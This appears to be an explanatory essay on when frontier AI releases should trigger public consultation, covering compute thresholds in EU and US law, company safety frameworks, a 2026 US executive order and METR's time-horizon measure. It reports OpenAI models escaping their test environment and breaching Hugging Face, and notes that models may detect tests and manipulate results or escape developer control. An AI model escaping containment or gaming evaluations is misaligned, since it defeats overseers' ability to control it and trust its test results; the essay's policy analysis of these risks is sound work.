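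### A class consultation on AI and cyberattacks

A country could apply the British model to AI by banning the release of any model that can carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided. Ministers could lift the ban for a defined class of models after consulting the public and getting the legislature's approval. A regulator would then license each model in that class, much as the HFEA approves treatment for each patient.

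The consultation might concern models that run on the developer's own servers and are available only to vetted security companies, which would use them to find weaknesses before criminals do. It should ask whether to allow such releases as well as how to regulate them, because the 2014 consultation made the mistake of asking only about regulation. It should also describe the alternatives, such as letting only a government agency use the models. The organisers should announce beforehand how much weight they will give to recruited groups, surveys and volunteers, so that nobody can accuse them of choosing the most convenient result.

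Mitochondrial donation stays much the same from one patient to the next, but next year's AI model may be far more capable than the one people discussed. A permission for models "able to carry out a cyberattack unaided" sets only a minimum, which every stronger model would also meet, so it needs an upper limit too.

Suppose the public agreed to the release of models that can break into a small company's network in a standard test. A later model with similar results would need only a licence. A new consultation would be needed before releasing a model that could also shut down a simulated power grid, opening the original model to all customers, or publishing its weights. The permission could also expire after two years, in case criminals had found new uses for models that still passed the old tests.

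The British process took more than four years from request to vote, which is far too slow for AI, but the workshops, survey, meetings and questionnaire ran only from July to December 2012. Britain also had time to wait because the ban was already in force. Without a ban, a developer could release its model while the government was still recruiting people for the workshops.

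## Training-compute thresholds in AI law

No simple fact identifies a dangerous AI model, so lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York rely on a proxy, training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer that passes a set amount has to test its model, notify a regulator or publish information, depending on the law. None of these laws requires public consultation, though a consultation duty could use the same thresholds.

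### How to estimate training compute

A language model learns by predicting text, which it processes in tokens (words or pieces of words). As it trains, software keeps adjusting its parameters, the numbers also known as weights. The usual estimate of the total work is:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP (floating-point operations, such as additions and multiplications), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to improve the prediction takes roughly four more.

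Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, so N includes only the active ones. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 200 billion per token, N is 200 billion.

Suppose a developer trains that model on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP

This is more than twice the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> but less than a quarter of California's 10<sup>26</sup>. The developer would need to train the same model on about 83 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold.

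### What each threshold triggers

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on, for example, its test results or number of users.

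Developers of these models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations counts compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A developer that exceeds the threshold must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model.

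SB 53 places heavier duties on "large" developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including affiliates. These developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to a legislative analysis from the California Assembly, the bill sets no standards for these disclosures and only requires companies to explain whether and how they manage the risks.

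New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing to amendments that made it similar to SB 53. Illinois has since passed a frontier AI law too, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | In force |
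| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a report on each release; large developers also publish a safety framework | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Enacted, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

On the ladder of involvement, the American laws provide public notice, while the EU's also requires testing and lets a regulator examine the results. California's law lets developers publish a transparency report "at or before" deployment, according to National Law Review, so Californians have no right to see it before launch day. The law also doesn't require anyone to answer their comments.

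California's Department of Technology must consider input from academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies when it reviews the definition of a frontier model each year, according to Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. This is closer to consultation than anything SB 53 requires for the release of a model.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

The same part of the California code lists the qualities a good definition should have. Developers should be able to tell whether it covers them before they train or deploy a model, preferably as early as possible. The decision should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify it.

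Compute does well on the first two. A developer has to reserve chips and budget for a large training run, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts. SB 53 can therefore cover a company that has begun training and "intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold.

A regulator with access to the company's records can also check the reported total against the company's hardware. For example, 25,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second would take about 116 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup>. A company that had those chips for that long but claimed to have stayed far below the threshold would have to explain how it had used them. Training compute is therefore easier to verify than whether a model is "dangerous", which experts can argue about for months.

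Training compute is also somewhat related to a model's ability. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that a model's prediction errors fall predictably as its size, data and compute increase. Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold spares universities and small companies, and the companies that exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can probably afford to write a report. According to a comment by the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted by Willison, Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

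### Why the same compute now buys more

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with each operation. To measure this, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7.

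If those gains multiply, developers in 2025 needed about 1/44 of the compute they would have needed in 2019. A result that once took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would take about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, below even the EU's threshold. But the largest experiments used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, ten million times less than California's threshold, so the factor for frontier models could be quite different.

Reinforcement learning is another reason compute is a poor guide to ability. After a model has learned to predict text, developers have it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. On a general measure of capability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch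 AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that top scores on its capability index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup roughly coincided with the growing use of reinforcement learning, though that doesn't prove reinforcement learning caused it.

Compute used for reinforcement learning counts towards the legal threshold, but this training can change a model's abilities without adding much to the total. If the 200-billion-parameter model generated a trillion tokens of practice attempts and trained on all of them, it would need about eight operations per parameter for each token: two to generate it and six to train on it. That would add 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, increasing the total by less than 7%.

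Computation used to run a model doesn't count toward training-compute thresholds. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, or run many copies together, without changing its training compute.

Distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one, may be the least compute-intensive way to get a capable model below the threshold. Suppose a model with a trillion active parameters generates 500 billion tokens of training text, which takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A model with 20 billion parameters then trains on that text and other data, 5 trillion tokens in all, which takes another 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Even if the law counts both steps, the total is about a sixth of the EU threshold. The small model won't match the large one at everything, but it could learn a dangerous skill from it.

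Lawmakers can write rules that also cover distilled models. The RAISE bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 included models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute.

### Loopholes in the wording

SB 53's revenue test makes sense for a small business but not for a young AI company with billions of dollars from investors and few customers. Such a company could train the most capable model in the world and have to publish only the basic transparency report, not a safety framework.

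Another company can also modify a model without taking on the developer's duties. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, those duties normally apply to it only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, a third is 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, enough for a great deal of reinforcement learning.

An incident in July 2026 showed how little a compute threshold may cover. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that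 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law in August.

EU law was not much clearer. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the EU's rules might not cover the model OpenAI blamed for the breach. Herbosch (2026) later argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents might not be.

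Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, has blamed California's reliance on 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for the gap. That may be only part of the explanation. SB 53 separately limits which incidents companies must report, mostly to those involving death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so a lower compute threshold might not have changed the outcome. It also would not have led to a consultation before the hack, which happened during an internal test rather than after a release.

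### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, and that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, many of them considerably less. The Chinese technology outlets IT之家 and 机器之心 reported the statement in similar terms the next day, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) and *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) respectively. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic was therefore counting compute much as California does.

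The disclosure fits what Anthropic told Mollick about Sonnet 3.7, although the company then also expected future models to be much bigger. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing the information put the company at a competitive disadvantage. His statement is more credible because he also argued for a lower threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, though the statement also makes the company look efficient.

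In the LessWrong discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. He thinks the models below the threshold probably include several versions of Opus, another Claude model. He had guessed that Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and has now cut the estimate to about a quarter of that. If a well-informed outsider can be that far off, a compute threshold does badly on California's third quality, verifiability by outsiders, so a regulator would need the company's records to check it.

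If a law had required consultation at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases would have been exempt. The law might still have worked tolerably well this year if Nesov is right, because the public could have commented on the strongest models. But it may not keep working. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) on the same day as McCandlish's statement. 机器之心 reports Kaplan's view that a developer could stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in a single training run, as AI makes research more productive. Total compute would still matter, because companies need it for experiments and producing training data, but a threshold for individual runs might eventually cover no new models.

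A consultation duty would also give companies a stronger reason to stay below the threshold than current laws do. Few developers would redesign a model to avoid publishing a report, but many more might stop training at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to avoid a delay of several months.

### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that compute is meant to be an initial filter, not a measure of danger. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who research AI governance, argued that it should be used to pick out models that deserve a closer look, with precautions then based on other evidence. Most participants in the OECD's consultation took a similar view.

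This is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless. If a harmless model passes the threshold, someone spends a few days checking it before the developer releases it. It is a weaker answer to McCandlish's disclosure, which concerns capable models that fall below the threshold and so get no further check.

Defenders of compute thresholds can still argue that the most dangerous abilities need a lot of compute. Nesov estimates that even if new methods have made training three times as efficient, matching the first version of Fable would take about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. This is a guess based on another guess about how much compute Fable used, but it is a reason to try adjusting the threshold before abandoning it.

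### Compute and the four tests

Developers can determine training compute before release more easily than any trigger in the earlier sections. Further training after release adds to the total, but the developer can track it.

A compute threshold does much worse at identifying changes in which the public has a stake. The formula would give the same result for a translation model and a model that can break into hospital computers, if both were the same size and trained on the same amount of text. It also doesn't distinguish a model kept on the developer's own servers from one that anyone can download. Ireland's size thresholds for peat extraction had a similar problem.

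Companies would find it hard to falsify their training compute because they would have to hide records of chips, electricity and spending. But they could fairly easily stay below a threshold without breaking any rule by distilling a model or finding a more efficient training method, and they would often want to do so anyway to save money.

How often a compute threshold would trigger public consultation depends on where lawmakers set it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models that it believed had been trained with over 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (FLOP), and properly consulting the public on each would have been a heavy workload. A threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would require far fewer consultations but might miss some important releases.

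### Lowering, indexing or combining the threshold

California could change its threshold soon. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature would then have to act on them for the threshold to change. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* supports a narrow law, but argues that the law's value depends partly on whether California keeps the definition of a frontier model up to date.

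The simplest change is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for large developers, which would match the EU's figure. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. A lower threshold would cover more of the models that SB 53 now misses, but it would still become less useful as methods improved.

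Indexing would change the threshold automatically. If efficiency doubled every year, a law could halve the threshold every year, from 10<sup>26</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> and then 2.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. After four years it would be below the EU's current figure. Halving the threshold this way would keep it near a constant level of ability, but more models would pass it as the technology spread. A law could instead cover any model trained with at least, say, a third of the compute of the largest known run. That would keep the number of consultations down, but a model with a dangerous ability could fall outside the law because a competitor had trained a much bigger one. Either version would need an official estimate, of efficiency or of the largest run, which companies could dispute.

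The best option for public consultation is to combine compute with other conditions. The law could require screening for every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and consultation only if the model had a new dangerous ability or the developer planned to publish its weights. The model in the worked example, at 2.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, would be screened. The developer could then release it on its own servers without consultation if its main improvement was better Finnish, but would have to consult the public first if it could carry out a damaging cyberattack unaided.

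The distilled model, trained with 1.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, would still fall below the threshold. To cover it, the law would also have to require screening of any model trained on the output of a model above the threshold, however little compute its own training used.

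## Dangerous-capability tests in company policies and the 2026 US order

Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so developers also test for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons. The leading AI companies have published policies that link these abilities to stronger safeguards. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to develop a secret government test of models' hacking skills. None of these tests triggers public consultation.

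### How a test becomes a threshold

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model could do serious harm or help someone else do it. A company typically turns one into a threshold in four steps:

1. Analysts describe a threat, such as a biology graduate making a known pathogen with a model's help.
2. They choose tests to stand in for the threat. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so a company might question the model about laboratory mistakes, or see whether it helps beginners to grow a harmless microbe.
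3. The company decides which results would be too dangerous. It can set a score in advance or ask experts to weigh all the evidence.
4. The company adds safeguards to any model that reaches the threshold, such as filters that block questions about weapons and better protection against theft of the weights.

Cyber tests can closely resemble real attacks, because a developer can build a copy of a company's network and tell the model to break in. Biology tests are less direct. A model that answers every question about growing a virus may still be little help to someone who lacks the manual skill for lab work.

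*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, lists twelve developers with such policies, known as safety frameworks. The table below summarises the thresholds in three of these frameworks, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Framework | Biological and chemical thresholds | Cyber thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. A higher threshold covers new weapons that could do as much harm as COVID-19 | None in this policy |
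| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | "High": gives beginners meaningful help in making known weapons. "Critical": lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | "High": automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws. "Critical": does this against many well-defended critical systems without human help |
| Google DeepMind, version 3 (September 2025) | Helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe expected harm | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe expected harm |

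All of these thresholds are descriptions, so someone has to decide what "significantly" or "meaningful" means, much as officials had to interpret "reasonably anticipated" in the rules on virus research.

The choice of baseline also matters, partly because a fixed baseline stops a company from avoiding a threshold through a series of small upgrades. OpenAI compares a beginner using the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. For new weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

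Reaching a threshold does not usually stop a release, but Meta's framework is an exception. Under its three levels, as listed in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta can release a model rated "moderate", should not release one rated "high", and should stop developing one rated "critical".

### Who finds out

At OpenAI, an internal safety group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI publishes test results when it releases a model. Google aims to inform government authorities if a model reaches a threshold and poses a serious risk to public safety that the company has not dealt with.

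At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the company has assessed the risks well enough and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees. At least 200 employees see the full risk report.

Anthropic publishes a redacted version every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, but the policy does not require this analysis to appear before launch day. The policy requires outside review if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has reached the company's threshold for automating AI research. The trust can also demand a review of any report, though Anthropic may keep that review private. The policy does not require Anthropic to delay a model's release until either kind of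 review is finished.

None of the three companies has to invite public comments before it decides, so their frameworks provide public notice and sometimes expert review.

### Anthropic's February 2026 revision

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in 2023, and originally based it on "if-then" commitments. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that was far enough below the next threshold or already had the required safeguards. If Anthropic could not add the safeguards immediately, the policy required it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime.

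The third version, published on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if it paused while less careful developers carried on, the world could become less safe.

In explaining the change, Anthropic (2026) also admitted that its thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

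These trials are difficult because they need many participants. Suppose 20 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory procedure with the model and 20 attempt it without. Nine succeed with the model and five without it, a difference of 20 percentage points. With so few people, the true effect could be anything from a slight hindrance to a gain of almost 50 points. To detect a 20-point gain reliably, the trial would need nearly 90 people in each group.

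When Anthropic was unsure, it added the safeguards anyway. That is a sensible rule for a company, but Anthropic found that its uncertainty gave it a weak case for asking governments and competitors to act. A government that wanted to delay a release for consultation would have the same difficulty.

Opinions on the revision differed. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. Both points are reasonable, and together they show that a voluntary threshold is weak because the company can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

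Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The May version changed the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons to track the threat more closely, according to Anthropic. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, but it does not have to seek outside comment.

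### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the model discovered thousands of serious security flaws, and all the major browsers and operating systems had some of them. A criminal with the same model could have used flaws like these to break into a huge number of computers.

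Anthropic withheld the model from general sale and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with about 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

Anthropic's decision to limit the release was the year's best-known decision to hold back a model, and it depended on the company's judgement. No law required it, and Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold that could have triggered it. A separate document, which Anthropic published to comply with California's SB 53, covers cyberattacks and sorts models into tiers by ability.

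The public learned about the model's abilities after Anthropic had chosen the partners. There was good reason not to publish the details of each flaw, since criminals could have used them before software companies released fixes. But people did not need those details to have an opinion on who should get the model first. A small hospital uses the same operating systems as a large bank but had to wait for software companies to send it the fixes. In his June order, Trump later directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

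Consulting the public in April would have had a serious drawback. The partners' head start would last only until somebody else built a similar model, and a three-month consultation might have used up most of it. A class consultation held a year earlier could have settled who should get the first model with such abilities, and for how long, without delaying the repairs.

### Executive Order 14409

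Two months after the Mythos announcement, on 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up the following procedure:

1. Officials develop a classified way of testing how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Other officials advise.
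3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners. The order sets no minimum time between that release and general sale, so the partners might have months to prepare or only a day.

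Every step in the order that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order says its section on frontier models does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this clause rules out an FDA for AI, but that the order still creates a government test that can show when a model has become dangerous, which a compulsory system would need.

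An abandoned draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Ninety days might have left time for a short public consultation after the tests. Thirty days would barely be enough for the tests, and European environmental law gives the public at least 30 days just to comment on a report.

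The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the system could miss dangerous models if developers refuse to take part, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. The order's test also covers only cyber abilities, so it would exclude a model that could help someone make a pathogen unless that model was also good at hacking.

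### The unpublished framework

The order directed officials to design the voluntary framework with AI developers and gave the public no role. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the framework was finished but would not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House also would not disclose who had seen it.

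Officials met staff from large technology companies the next day, and some details still became public. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) then reported that the policy would not apply to models with downloadable weights, according to three people familiar with it. These models were still less capable than the best American ones, so the exemption may have made little difference at first. As they improve, the exemption will exclude the releases that are hardest to reverse.

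In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Their main complaint, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, was that the largest companies had seen the rules, while smaller developers and those with open models had mostly been left out and had to guess what the rules were. In October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced the framework, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers.

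### Licensing in practice

The order gives officials no power to stop a release, but they had other ways to do so. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, describes two cases that followed. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared the model for a broad launch by 8 July.

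Conner's think tank leans left, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation made the same charge in June. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement an involuntary licensing system in practice and said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence.

What officials did can be defended. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and a government that learns of a dangerous model can't always wait for Congress to pass a law. OpenAI agreed to a request rather than being required to get a licence, but it had just watched the Commerce Department withdraw a competitor's product, so it had a strong reason to agree. Two cases in one month do not establish a permanent system, but they do show that the administration could decide when a model reached the public.

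This practice has a weak legal basis. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licences without using an existing statutory power or getting a new law from Congress.

Others think any form of licensing would be a mistake. The free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI) warns that it could protect established companies from new competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell rival models. These risks are real, but informal licensing carries them too, and it gives companies less idea of what to expect.

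The events of June were a missed opportunity for public consultation. Consultation works best when an authority has a decision to make, and officials were deciding on individual releases. They did so without published criteria, a comment period or a duty to give reasons.

### What can reasonably stay secret

The government has good reasons to keep the test secret. If developers knew the questions, they could train a model to do badly on them, or add filters that block those exact tasks and little else. Foreign hackers could learn which techniques the NSA considers difficult, and the test might include security flaws that nobody has fixed yet. Companies also need to know that officials will protect their trade secrets, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a large government store of sensitive information about models could attract attackers.

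These reasons don't justify hiding the whole framework. The White House could keep the details of the tests secret and still publish a general description of the abilities that make a model "covered", say who chooses the trusted partners, and announce each decision afterwards with its main reasons. None of this would help anyone attack a power station. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith".

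Consulting people about a secret test result is harder but still possible. The government could give security clearance to a small panel of citizens, much as the 2026 policy on virus research lets local residents join review committees under non-disclosure agreements. The panel could see the evidence and publish a recommendation without revealing that evidence. Everyone else would have to trust the panel, but that is easier than trusting officials who publish nothing.

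### A limit of 50 people or $1 billion

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a more formal system, in which laws would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and answer to a government agency with the power to act. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would apply these duties to models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by developers that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

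By October Anthropic had presented lawmakers with a draft bill, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), which relies on a Politico report. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess developers and their models. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after finishing its assessment to tell the department. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model's release or stop people from using it.

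The judge could act only on a "foreseeable, imminent risk" that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Critics called the proposal autocratic and accused technology companies of deciding how many deaths are acceptable. This criticism is partly unfair, because every safety rule accepts some risk and publishing a number at least lets people argue about it. California already uses similar figures to define a catastrophe. A clear limit would also make it harder for a government to block a model because it dislikes its developer.

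However, the critics are right that the company should not set the number. A developer benefits from a high limit, and the experts in the 2024 survey firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone. Congress could change Anthropic's figures before passing the bill, but it would still start from a number chosen by a company the law would regulate.

The reported wording also states how large the harm must be but not how likely, and a risk threshold needs both. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing an attack that kills 1,000 people next month, and another has a 90% chance of causing one that kills 40. The second would cause more deaths on average, 36 compared with 10, but only the first could meet the threshold. A judge would then have to decide whether a 1% chance is an "imminent risk". The British nuclear limits described earlier avoid this problem because they state a probability.

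The threshold for stopping a release is a good subject for public consultation. Without seeing classified evidence, people could discuss how many deaths, how much damage and what probability should be enough to stop one, and they would need to do this only once every few years. The draft, as reported, doesn't give the public this role, though a court case would probably be more open than a classified test.

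### How reliable the tests are

All of these systems depend on tests that can miss a dangerous ability, partly because testers may not try as hard as a determined attacker would. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, a tester who tries once will usually miss the ability, while an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success.

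Models may also behave differently during tests. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that they may increasingly be able to detect tests and manipulate the results.

Some results also depend on judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it wanted.

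A reassuring result can also go out of date quickly. Under Anthropic's policy, an early argument that a model will not commit serious sabotage may rely heavily on the model's limited abilities. When it does, the next model needs a new assessment.

Anthropic recognises that heavy redactions could leave readers of a public report without enough information to decide whether they agree with its conclusions, which would be a serious problem for a consultation based on it. Outside reviewers would see a nearly complete version, but Anthropic describes these reviews as an experiment because no established organisations or procedures exist for them.

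### Capability thresholds as a consultation trigger

Dangerous-capability thresholds identify changes in which the public has a stake much better than compute thresholds do, because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used to train it. Their main limitation is that they cover only dangers someone has thought to test for.

A developer can test for dangerous capabilities before release, but the results may not show clearly whether a model has reached the threshold, as Anthropic discovered. A consultation law would therefore need a rule for doubtful cases. The safest rule would require consultation unless the developer can show that the model is below the threshold. This would lead to some unnecessary consultations, but without this rule a company could avoid consultation by running a trial too small to prove anything.

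Voluntary thresholds are also easy to avoid. A company can rewrite its policy, choose easier tests or decline to take part in the government's review. A law could prevent most of this by giving the tests to an independent body and keeping the questions secret, which is one thing the US order gets right. The law would also have to cover downloadable models, which the White House framework reportedly leaves out.

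Once one frontier model can help a beginner make a weapon, most later ones probably can too, so requiring a consultation for every model that reaches a capability threshold would soon lead to far too many. The new-ingredient approach from drug law would avoid this by requiring consultation only for the first model to reach each threshold. With two cyber thresholds and two biological ones, and separate consultations for hosted models and downloadable weights, there would be at most eight consultations, however many models companies released.

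## Autonomy and general-capability measures as triggers

Measuring autonomy or general capability could help identify a model with dangers nobody has thought to test for. A model that can complete a week's programming alone, or help design its successor, could do many things, some of them harmful.

Three broader measures are available, though none of them triggers public consultation today. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimates the length of tasks a model can complete. Anthropic has a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on how well a model predicts text.

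### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes at a given success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation works it out:

1. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed.
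2. An AI model attempts each task six times, which makes about 1,000 attempts in all.
3. Analysts fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.

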